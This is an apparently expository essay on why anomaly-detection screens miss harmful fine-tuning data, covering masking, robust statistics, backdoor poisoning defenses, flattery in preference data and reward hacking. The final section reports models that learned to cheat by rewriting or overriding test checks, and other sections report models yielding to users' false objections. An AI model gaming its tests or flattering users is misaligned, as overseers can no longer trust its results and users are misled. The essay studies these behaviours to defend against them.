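Suppose a developer screens 10,000 replies by length. Of these, 2,000 have between 10 and 100 words and 8,000 have between 100 and 1,000, and within each group all lengths are equally common. There are about 22 replies at each short length and about 9 at each long one, so a density screen flags the long replies first. The developer could instead measure length by its base-10 logarithm, a natural choice if the difference between 20 and 40 words matters as much as the difference between 200 and 400. Each group then covers one unit of the scale. The density is about 2,560 replies per unit at 50 words and about 10,230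 at 500 words, so the screen flags the short replies first, even though the replies are the same.

The even-spread assumption also depends on the scale used for length. If harm is spread evenly over the number of words, 91% of the harmful replies are long, but if it is spread evenly over the logarithm of that number, only 50% are. These two assumptions are incompatible, and "assume nothing about q" gives no reason to prefer either.

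The probability of harm does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates divides both q(x) and m(x) by the same |f′(x)|, so their ratio stays the same. If 80 of the 8,000 long replies are harmful, the share is 1% on either scale. Le Lan and Dinh therefore see more promise in methods that compare two densities, though someone still has to specify the second density.

They also show how bad the dependence can get. Replacing each value with the fraction of the data below it makes the density the same everywhere, so every example ties. One can even produce almost any ranking to order. Choose a positive score s(x) that never comes too close to zero, and use the coordinates

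f(x) = ∫ m(t)/s(t) dt

Then f′(x) = m(x)/s(x), so by the formula above, the density in the new coordinates is s(x). In two or more dimensions, requiring the overall distribution to have a familiar shape, such as a bell curve, does not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

One can reply that nobody chooses coordinates to fool a screen. A language model's representation tends to put conversations with similar meanings close together, which reflects real knowledge about text. There is good evidence that the choice of representation matters. Spectral signatures worked on learned representations of images but failed on raw pixels, and *Brittle Features May Help Anomaly Detection* (2021) found this choice more important than the choice of detector.

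A representation that suits one kind of anomaly may be wrong for another. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) describes two hypothetical companies that study cars. One wants to spot new car models, so it needs a representation that ignores driving style. The other wants to spot unusual driving, so it needs one that ignores the car model. The data alone doesn't determine which representation is correct. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) found cases in which very expressive image representations missed even simple anomalies, and concluded that someone has to steer the representation toward the attributes that matter.

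The reply is right that a well-chosen representation can reflect knowledge about harm, but the developer needs a source for that knowledge. A developer who suspects flattery can use a representation that records tone and ignores topic. Even then, how rare an example looks depends on the scale. If the representation rates flattery from 0 to 10, squaring the ratings makes the top of the scale sparser and the bottom denser. A developer looking for harms that nobody has thought of has no specific suspicion to guide the choice of representation.

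The formula does not apply directly to scores based on a language model's loss, because text is discrete. Le Lan and Dinh note that similar arbitrary choices arise for text, such as how to split words into tokens.

### One dataset, two explanations

A developer who has only the unlabeled dataset can estimate m, but cannot recover p and ε from it without further assumptions. Take the totals from the concentrated case, and compare two ways of splitting them:

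| Region | Total | Harmful if ε = 1% | Harmful if ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and careers | 5,000 | 90 | 0 |
| Coding help | 3,000 | 9 | 0 |
| Recipes | 1,500 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare diseases and Faroese grammar | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Both splits satisfy Huber's formula and produce the same m. Under the 1% split, flagging the sparsest region removes 500 harmless conversations and no harmful ones. Under the 5% split, it removes all the harmful conversations and nothing else. Many other splits fit equally well, including one in which nothing is harmful. Collecting more data does not show which split is correct, because a larger sample only improves the estimate of m.

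Knowing p narrows the possibilities but does not settle ε, as Blanchard and colleagues show. Suppose that 1% of the data is flattering, and the developer knows p exactly. The same m would also result if 2% of the data were harmful and half of the harmful examples had exactly the same distribution as the good ones:

0.98p + 0.02(½p + ½q) = 0.99p + 0.01q

The dataset might contain another 100 harmful conversations that look the same as harmless ones in the representation. Blanchard and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that no part of q is hidden in this way. The contamination fraction is then the smallest one that can explain the difference between m and p, which is 1 minus the lowest value of m(x)/p(x) anywhere in the representation.

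This gives the correct 1% in the concentrated case, because one region contains no flattery. In the even case it gives only about 0.5%, because every region contains some. The result is still a lower bound on ε if the assumption is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, for continuous data, no useful upper bound exists without assumptions about the distributions. Comparing a dataset with a trusted sample can reveal that something in it is different, but can never rule out remaining harmful data.

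Given p, the ratio m(x)/p(x) ranks examples correctly under any split that fits, even though those splits differ in ε. The developer then knows which examples are the most suspect but not how many to remove.

### Estimating the good data is a different task

Huber's 1964 problem was to estimate the center of a bell curve when some of the measurements might be wrong, not to find the wrong measurements. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) describes outliers in this tradition as a nuisance in estimation. In intrusion detection, by contrast, the model of normal behavior is of interest only as a way to find intrusions. A developer screening fine-tuning data has a similar goal, which is to find the harmful examples.

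Estimation still works well when the data could be split into good points and contamination in several ways. Diakonikolas and Kane show that two bell curves with slightly different centers can produce exactly the same mixture once an adversary adds the right contamination to each. With 1% contamination in one dimension, the centers can differ by only about 0.025 standard deviations, so a statistician who picks the wrong curve still gets nearly the right answer. But the wrong curve gives the wrong labels. In the limiting case, all the contamination lies on the other side of the midpoint between the two centers from the good curve's center, so a statistician who picks the wrong curve will place it on the wrong side.

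The difference is clearer in high dimensions. In a bell-shaped cloud with 10,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical example lies about 100 units from the center. An adversary can put harmful examples at the same distance in random directions, where they may be impossible to tell from good ones. These examples hardly change the estimate of the center because their effects on the average largely cancel out. If the harmful 1% all lie in the same direction, they shift the average by about one unit, but they also stretch the cloud in that direction, which an algorithm can detect. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm only needs to detect the "consequential outliers", the ones that can noticeably move the estimate.

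An example that has little effect on the average representation may still affect the trained model. If the flattering conversations lie in random directions, they barely change the average, but each one still trains the model on a reply that praises a bad idea. A good estimate of the center therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well.

The two aims can even conflict. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, start from Huber's mixture and correct the estimated density with outside evidence:

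corrected density ∝ m(x) × exp(T(x)/β)

Here T(x) is higher for examples that the evidence suggests are normal, and β controls how much the evidence counts. In the concentrated case, setting T(x)/β to −3 in the money and careers region and 0 elsewhere cuts that region's density by a factor of about 20 relative to the others. It then becomes the first region to flag, which is correct because it has the highest share of harm. But the correction makes the estimate of p worse by Patra and Ben Taieb's test of closeness to the good distribution, because 4,910 of the 5,000 conversations in the region are harmless.

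Labeling also depends more heavily on ε than estimation does. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), the task is to score n examples from the same kind of mixture so that the εn highest-scoring examples, rounded up, are exactly the ones from the bad distribution. A developer who does not know ε cannot tell how many of the highest-scoring examples to label as bad. Estimation mostly avoids this difficulty, because an estimator can be as accurate without knowing ε as with it, as *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (2022) shows.

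It is much harder to say how accurate the estimate is, as Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*. Suppose a statistician estimates the center of a one-dimensional bell curve from n clean measurements. If the statistician knows the measurements are clean, the margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. If the statistician must allow for up to 5% contamination, the best possible margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), even though the data is clean. Halving it then requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 measurements to 10 quadrillion.

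## Masking and swamping

Premise 4 is that the harmful examples do not distort the estimate of normal. A group of outliers can distort it enough that the screen misses harmful examples (masking) or flags good ones (swamping).

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) defines both effects by comparing test results with and without an outlier. Outlier A masks outlier B if a test identifies B only when A is absent. Outlier A swamps an ordinary point if a test identifies that point only when A is present. To check whether masking explains why a harmful example was missed, one can delete the other harmful examples and score it again. The 100 flattering conversations built from one template mask each other under a nearest-neighbor score if any one of them would look isolated without its near-copies. ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detectors,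 includes a test with duplicated anomalies. A flattering conversation that closely resembles harmless advice would score low even without the others, so masking would not explain why it was missed.

Wheatley and Sornette quote a classic text on outliers, which concluded that "none of the solutions proposed is entirely satisfactory" for masking. They consider swamping less serious, because masking can prevent any discovery. But if a developer deletes everything flagged, swamping also removes good data.

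### How a cluster hides itself

Suppose a screen gives each example a single score and flags any score more than three standard deviations from the mean. The clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every harmful example scores 10. If the developer knew the clean mean and standard deviation, the harmful examples would be impossible to miss. But the developer has to compute both from all the scores together. If a share ε of the examples is harmful and each scores c, then

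mean = εc

variance = (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)c²

The term (1 − ε) is the spread of the clean scores, and ε(1 − ε)c² comes from the gap between the two groups. The z-score of a harmful example, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is

z = (1 − ε)c / √[(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)c²]

When contamination rises from 1% to 10%, the harmful examples' distance from the mean falls from about 7 standard deviations to about 2.9, and the rule goes from flagging all of them to flagging none.

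More extreme harmful scores would not help. Dropping the clean examples' spread from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

z ≤ (1 − ε)c / √[ε(1 − ε)c²] = √[(1 − ε)/ε]

The harmful score c cancels out. At 10% contamination the bound is exactly 3, so a cluster that holds a tenth of the data cannot be more than three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. Moving the cluster farther away raises the standard deviation almost in proportion. If the harmful scores differ, the bound applies to their average, so some may exceed it, but they cannot all do so.

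A three-sigma rule also can never flag more than a ninth of the data, however the harmful scores are arranged. This is because squared z-scores always average 1 over a dataset, and every flagged example has a squared z-score above 9.

| Harmful share | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of harmful examples | Upper bound | Score from median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.41 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
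| 5% | 0.5 | 2.39 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.15 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 4.96 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

In a small dataset, one bad value is enough to cause masking. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) gives an example with five measurements, one of them badly wrong. Its z-score is only 1.79, little more than the 1.41 of the largest value in the correct data. With the usual sample standard deviation, no value in a set of five can have a z-score above 1.79.

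The flattering conversations make up 1% of the running example, so masking would not stop this rule from flagging them if they really scored 10. But ε is the harmful share of whatever group the developer uses to compute the mean. If the developer scores each topic separately, and 90 of the 600 conversations about investments are flattering, then ε is 15% and the bound is 2.4.

### Ordinary examples that look anomalous

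The last row of the table also shows how swamping can happen. With 40% contamination the mean is 4, so the harmful examples are 6 units away from it. Clean examples that score below −2 are farther away. These are about 2.3% of the clean examples, or 1.4% of the dataset, so a screen that flags the farthest 1% flags only clean examples.

Swamping can start at much lower shares of harmful data when a screen flags examples that are far from a fitted relationship. Suppose a developer predicts how warm each reply is from how sensible the user's plan is, and flags replies that are far from the prediction. Flattering conversations combine terrible plans with very warm replies. Enough of them would tilt the fitted line, and honest replies that discourage terrible plans would then look too cold.

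Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, simulated this kind of distortion. They generated 200 cases with ten predictors and ten responses each, and contaminated 20 of them. They first fitted the data by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, so a few distant cases can strongly affect the fit. Their cutoff should flag about 1% of clean cases, or roughly two of the 180. Under least squares, several contaminated cases fell below the cutoff and many clean ones exceeded it. Under a robust fit that gives little or no weight to extreme deviations, all 20 contaminated cases exceeded the cutoff and almost all the clean ones fell below it.

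Centofanti and colleagues measured the deviations with the true error covariance, so the mistakes under least squares came only from the distorted fit. However, the result comes from one simulated dataset, and its clean cases follow the linear model that both methods assume.

### Estimates that resist a minority

One remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD, the median distance from the median). Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826. *LaRA* (2026) explains that this scaling makes the MAD match the standard deviation for a bell curve, so existing thresholds can still be used. At 10% contamination, the median in the example is 0.14 and the scaled MAD is 1.14. The harmful examples score about 8.6, well above 3. Moving them from 10 to 1,000 would change neither estimate, because the median depends on how many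 scores lie on each side of it, not how far away they are.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad value can do this to a mean or a standard deviation, so their breakdown point is practically 0% in a large dataset. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* gives 25% for the interquartile range and about 50% for the median and the MAD.

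No sensible estimate of a dataset's center stays reliable once half the data is corrupted. Suppose half the dataset is a clean cluster, and the other half is an exact copy that an attacker has shifted by some distance. The data would look the same if the shifted half were the clean one, so an estimate that always stays near the clean half must also stay near the shifted half. It cannot stay near both once the distance is large enough. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) gives the same limit for every affine equivariant estimator, meaning one whose results shift, rotate and rescale with the data. When more than half the data is harmful, a robust method may learn the harmful pattern as normal.

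A screen based on the median and MAD can miss harmful examples even when their share of the data is well below the 50% breakdown point. If they make up 30% of the data and score 5 instead of 10, rescoring them with the median and MAD gives only 2.4, so a cutoff of 3 misses them all.

The clean majority can also disappear sooner than expected. Centofanti and colleagues point out that if 1% of the numbers in a table are bad and each case consists of 102 numbers, about 64% of cases contain at least one bad number. Likewise, if 1% of the sentences in a corpus were bad and randomly distributed, about 64% of 102-sentence documents would contain at least one.

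The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) does a similar job to the median and MAD in several dimensions. From n examples, it selects the h examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and computes the mean and covariance from those alone. *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) explains that the determinant corresponds to the volume of an ellipsoid around the examples, so the method picks the most concentrated subset. Every example then gets a Mahalanobis distance computed from this mean and covariance. Examples outside the subset affect only their own distances, so an extreme outlier cannot mask a milder one, as *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) notes.

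Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, tested MCD on 59 Italian wines described by 13 constituents. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of the wines, but the MCD distances showed seven clear outliers and a few mild ones.

The developer has to choose h. Setting it to about half of n gives a breakdown point of nearly 50%, and setting it to three quarters gives 25%, but a smaller subset makes the estimate noisier. On clean, bell-shaped data in two dimensions, the half-of-n setting needs about 17 times as much data as ordinary variance estimates to be equally precise. Hubert and colleagues reduce this factor to about 2.2 by recomputing the estimate from every example within a cutoff distance.

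The method is harder to use on high-dimensional data. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five examples per dimension, so a representation of 4,096 numbers would need over 20,000 conversations, twice as many as in the running example. A variant of the method works with fewer by regularizing the covariance matrix. A program also can't check every possible subset, so it starts from small random samples, keeps the h examples closest to each, and repeats until the determinant stops falling. Each starting sample has one more example than there are dimensions, so samples free of harmful examples become rarer as dimensions are added. At 10% contamination, 73% of samples are free of them in two dimensions, where a sample has three examples, but only 0.5% are in 50 dimensions, where it has 51.

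Exact ties also weaken the method. If 4,000 of 10,000 examples share the same value of one feature, 1,000 bad examples with that value could join them to form a flat subset of 5,000 with zero volume. By the formula Hubert and colleagues give, the breakdown point at h = 5,000 would then be only 10%.

The method also assumes that the good data forms a single symmetric cloud. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (Avanzi, Lavender and colleagues, 2022) warns that the method can misclassify skewed data, such as insurance claims. The chosen subset must also be free of bad data, but near-identical flattering conversations close to the center of the data would make the subset more compact, so the method would tend to include them.

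Robust estimates are also more likely to flag harmless minorities. If a tenth of the dataset consisted of chess problems that scored 10, their standardized score would be 2.9 under the three-sigma rule, which would not flag them, but 8.6 under the median-based rule, which would flag them all. Repairing premise 4 therefore makes the screen depend more on premise 3, that data in sparse regions is mostly harmful.

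### Robust covariance before a spectral test

Spectral signatures are vulnerable to masking because they measure variation in the contaminated data. Tran and colleagues require nearly all the poisoned examples to fall beyond some cutoff along the direction of greatest variance, and nearly all the clean ones to fall within it. If the clean examples vary more along a direction that doesn't separate the two groups, the test uses that direction, and the poisoned examples may lie near the middle of it.

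In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed that the test can then make an attack more successful. They added 125 images, each with one altered pixel, to a class of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The trained network misclassified 62.7% of marked images as the attacker wanted without a defense, and 83.4% after the spectral defense, because the defense had removed clean images and so increased the poisoned share.

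Their own method, SPECTRE, reduced this to 0.0%. It removes examples and retrains the network much as the spectral defense does, but scores the examples differently:

1. Keep only the k directions in which a class's representations vary most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust method.
3. Whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples should vary equally in every direction.
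4. Score each example by its squared distance from the estimated mean, giving more weight to directions in which the whitened data still varies too much.

Hayase and colleagues then tested what whitening and robust estimation each contribute. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed in four of their attacks.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
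|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One altered pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Blended images with correct labels | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Robust estimation helped most when the attacker used few poisoned images with pixel or wave triggers. Ordinary whitening did almost as well as robust estimation against the blended images.

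*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) proves that the other two versions can fail completely. In its construction, the clean data varies widely in every direction except one, and all the poison sits at a single point along that direction. Without whitening, the test measures examples along one of the wide directions, where the poison is close to the center. It removes only clean examples, so the poisoned share rises.

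Ordinary whitening includes the poison when it computes the covariance, so the combined data ends up with a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, and no direction stands out. The test then in effect picks a direction at random, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the poison. As in the z-score example, the poison inflates the spread that the method divides by. The proof covers only scores along a single direction, whereas SPECTRE combines several, which may be why ordinary whitening sometimes worked in the experiments.

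Wang and colleagues also prove that robust whitening works when clean and poisoned representations each follow a bell curve and the two are far enough apart. The filter can then cut the poisoned share from α to a constant times α³, so 10% poison would fall to 0.1% times that constant. But the required number of examples grows at least as fast as d²/α³, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 dimensions and 1% poison, that is 10 billion examples before any constants, so the guarantee does not cover a typical fine-tuning dataset.

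SPECTRE's performance depends on k, the number of directions it keeps from the representations. A class of 5,000 images is too small for a robust covariance estimate of representations with 4,096 numbers each, so it keeps only k directions. Keeping too few can discard the one that separates the poison, and keeping too many makes the covariance estimate unreliable. In its worst case, the method removed none of the poison with k fixed at 20 and 4% with k fixed at 100. Hayase and colleagues instead choose the k that leaves the highest average outlier score after a trial removal. This approach removed at least 87.1% of the poison in every attack.

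Even a little poison that gets past a filter can matter if training continues for long enough. Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. In their experiment on handwritten digits, 15% of clients were malicious, and SPECTRE was used to filter the clients in every round. After 1,200 rounds the attack succeeded 99% of the time, because a little poison had got through in each round. The success rate fell to 0.7% when a second model, trained on filtered data and stopped early, made the predictions that the attacker wanted to control.

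In their experiments, the model learned the backdoor more slowly than the main task when 3% of clients were malicious, and faster when 25% were. This fits the idea that the amount of poison helps explain the conflicting advice about high-loss and low-loss examples.

### Removing examples one at a time

An older remedy is to remove outliers in steps. An inward test checks the most extreme example, removes it if it fails, and repeats until an example passes. In the 10% case above, the first harmful example has a z-score of 2.9, so it passes and the test stops without removing anything.

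An outward test starts with the least extreme of the suspected outliers. The developer guesses a maximum number of outliers, r, sets aside the r − 1 most extreme examples, and compares the next most extreme one with the rest. If the test doesn't flag that example, it moves on to the next more extreme one. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are harmful. With r = 500, about 5% of the remaining examples are harmful, the z-score is 3.9, and the test flags that example and the 499 set aside. With r = 50, the z-score is only 2.9, and the test finds nothing. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, so the individual comparisons have to be stricter.

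Wheatley and Sornette prefer a modified inward test. It still begins with the most extreme example, but it leaves the m most extreme examples out of the measure of spread, where m is the largest plausible number of outliers. In their simulations, this test was as powerful as outward testing. Masking was worst when the outliers formed a tight cluster, and the most powerful method for clusters was a model with a separate component for the outliers. They studied one-dimensional samples with particular kinds of tails, so their results may not apply to a language model's representations.

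A developer could also measure how much a result changes after dropping each example, without estimating what is normal. Masking and swamping affect this approach too. In *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017) simulated a case in which such a measure flagged nearly all the ordinary points. To address this, they recompute each point's influence alongside many random subsets of the other points, hoping that some subsets contain few influential points. They use a point's highest influence across the subsets to help reveal masking and its lowest to help avoid swamping.

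Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, give a simple example of masking. They generated 1,000 points with a downward trend and ten more far off to one side. A line fitted to all the points had a slope of 0.52, and dropping the ten distant points changed it to −0.99. But when they ranked points by the effect of dropping each one alone, the top ten included both distant and ordinary points. Removing those top ten left the slope positive.

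The distant points mask one another because dropping one leaves nine others to keep the line in place. Huang and colleagues prove that with two such points, the summed effects of dropping each one alone can shrink to zero as the points move farther away, even though dropping both changes the slope substantially. Similarly, dropping one of the flattering conversations leaves 99 others that teach the same habit, so each may look harmless.

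Repeatedly removing the most influential point and refitting the model identified exactly the ten distant points. Researchers have constructed artificial datasets that defeat this procedure, but Huang and colleagues found no realistic datasets that do. However, a developer who measured each conversation's effect by retraining would need about a million fine-tuning runs to remove 100 of 10,000 conversations this way.

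Estimating the effects from derivatives would reduce the number of runs to about 100, one after each removal. This approximation also found the ten distant points, but it failed when there was only one outlier. That outlier was so far away that the fitted line passed almost exactly through it, so its error was close to zero and the approximation ranked an ordinary point above it.

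## When harmful examples are common

Premise 1 is that harmful examples are a small minority. When they are the majority, a rarity screen can flag the clean examples instead.

### When most of the data is harmful

In the masking example, clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every harmful example scores 10. If 60% of the dataset is harmful, the overall mean is 6. The harmful examples are then 4 units from the mean, while a typical clean example is 6 units away. About 98% of clean examples score below 2, which puts them farther from the mean than any harmful example, so the AUROC is about 0.02. A developer who deletes the tenth of the data farthest from the mean deletes only clean examples, and the harmful share rises from 60% to 67%.

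The three-sigma rule does no damage here only because it flags nothing. With a standard deviation of 4.9, a clean example would have to score below about −8.8 to be flagged.

The median and MAD do worse, because once more than half the examples are harmful, the clean ones look like outliers. If the harmful scores vary around 10 as much as the clean ones vary around 0, the median of the whole dataset is 9.0 and the scaled MAD is 2.9. A typical clean example is then 3.1 scaled MADs from the median, and a typical harmful one is 0.3. With a cutoff of 3, the screen flags about 65% of the clean examples and practically none of the harmful ones.

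Reversing the screen would fix this, but only if the developer already knew that most of the data was harmful. A dataset with 60% of its scores near 10 and 40% near 0 looks the same whichever group is harmful.

### A short list of answers

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what an algorithm can learn when only a share α of the data is good and the rest could be anything. If α is below one half, an algorithm can't reliably return a single right answer, but it can sometimes return a short list that contains one. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers and guarantee that at least one is accurate to within a given error. In the example above, α is 0.4, and the list would have two candidates for the center of the good data, one near 0 and one near 10.

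The list can be short because a wrong answer needs a lot of data to support it. A group of bad examples can pass for the good data only if it is about as large, and at most 1/α groups of that size fit in the dataset, or ten if a tenth of the data is good. Bad examples outside such groups do less damage. Charikar and colleagues explain that those resembling the good data can bias the answer only slightly, while those that would bias it a lot look different enough for an algorithm to separate them out.

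The answers get less accurate as the share of good data, α, shrinks. Suppose the good data has a variance of at most σ² in every direction. When more than half the data is good, the algorithm can estimate the good data's mean with an error proportional to σ. When less than half is good, the best answer on the list has an error of about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If a tenth of the data is good, that is about 3.2σ.

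Choosing from the list requires outside information. Charikar and colleagues consider a developer who also has a few verified examples, drawn from the same distribution as the good data. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of m, so choosing among 100 candidates requires roughly twice as many as choosing among ten. In the example above, one verified score would nearly always be enough to identify the right candidate.

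If k verified examples would be enough to learn from, a developer who has none can draw random groups of k examples from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each group. If 40% of the data is good (α = 0.4) and k is 3, a group is entirely good 6.4% of the time, or about once in 16 draws. After 16 or more draws, the developer's list of answers probably includes a good one, but the developer still can't tell which it is.

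A few checked conversations could therefore be very useful for fine-tuning data. But the checker must recognize flattery as harmful, and the conversations must represent the good data as a whole. Checked conversations about recipes would not help a developer decide whether candid or flattering investment advice is normal.

### Harm that people prefer

Harmful examples can become common in a dataset without an attacker and without the developers knowing. Human preference data is one place to look for them. Developers show people two or more replies to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train a model to favor replies like it. If people like being flattered, flattery would be common in the preferred replies.

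Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often this happens in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on pairs of chatbots, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each reply validated the user's claims, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its grades matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test examples. The last column below excludes ties.

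| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These figures overstate the problem, because agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery. When users made valid factual claims, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They add that a model might still learn to associate agreement in general with reward from data in which most of the agreement is justified.

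The gap was larger in some cases where agreement does harm. It was 23.4 points when users of Chatbot Arena made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which means the more agreeable reply won at least 62% of the time when the two differed. A screen that learned what is normal from those votes would treat it as normal to tell people who are in the wrong that they are right. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points in the other direction, so the result depends heavily on who is choosing and what they were asked to do.

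Refusals show a stronger pattern. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring differences between the two replies in a pair without deciding in advance what to look for. Their program learns 32 differences per dataset, a language model describes each one, and a regression estimates how much it changes a reply's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering a reply's chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points. This difference appeared in 16% of the pairs. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which it was strongest and found replies that correctly refused toxic requests, often next to replies that produced the unsafe content, and raters overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply.

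Raters rarely preferred the refusal in those pairs, so a rarity screen would tend to flag the votes worth keeping. A model trained to predict the votes picked the right answer on a safety test only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Movva and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal difference was strongest, and accuracy rose to 46.2% with no measurable loss elsewhere. They could do this because they had read a description of the difference and judged it harmful. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points, so the safe choice is the common one there.

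In a third case, it is hard to say what share of the data is harmful. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked each version factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterward.

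Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the preference data involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to the user. The preferred replies agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced the behavior to the models that wrote the replies. In nearly half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small one wrote the rejected reply. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and training on the contrast between them passed on this tendency. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

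They also tried to remove the pairs that caused the sycophancy. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two replies, in the model's internal activations, matched the change that preference training had made to the model's behavior. In earlier work on another unwanted behavior, removing the top 30,000 pairs by this method had reduced that behavior by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 did not reduce the sycophancy. Training on a random 75,000 pairs produced as much sycophancy as training on the full dataset, so randomly discarding over 70% of the data would not reduce it either.

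Almost none of the pairs look harmful when read individually, but nearly every pair written by those two models contributes a little to the harm in the trained model. Premise 1 therefore holds if pairs are judged by reading them and fails if they are judged by their effect. Either way, there is no small group for a rarity screen to find. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, so other kinds of flattery may have more concentrated causes.

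### Cheating that spreads during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore writes its own training data, and the share of harmful examples can change during training. The usual harm is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern AI agents often cheat, for example by hard-coding the answers that automated tests check for.

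Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, followed this process from a small beginning. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file with the test that checks it, so it can either find a correct expression or cheat by rewriting the test to always pass. Khalifa and colleagues chose this set-up because other researchers, including MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, had documented the same kind of tampering in the training of production systems.

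The researchers first collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Following common practice, they kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test. This filter removes honest failures but keeps successful cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining data, or roughly 190 attempts. They fine-tuned several models on this data and then trained them with reinforcement learning.

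The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first, but some began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Neither learned to cheat when Khalifa and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning. Practically every time Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it overrode the function that checks the answer.

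A rarity screen would have been most likely to work at the start of training, when about one attempt in 80 was a cheat. Late in training, most transcripts contained nearly the same cheat. If a developer collected those late transcripts to fine-tune another model, a screen based on the bulk of the data would accept the ones that override the test and flag the ones that do the arithmetic honestly.

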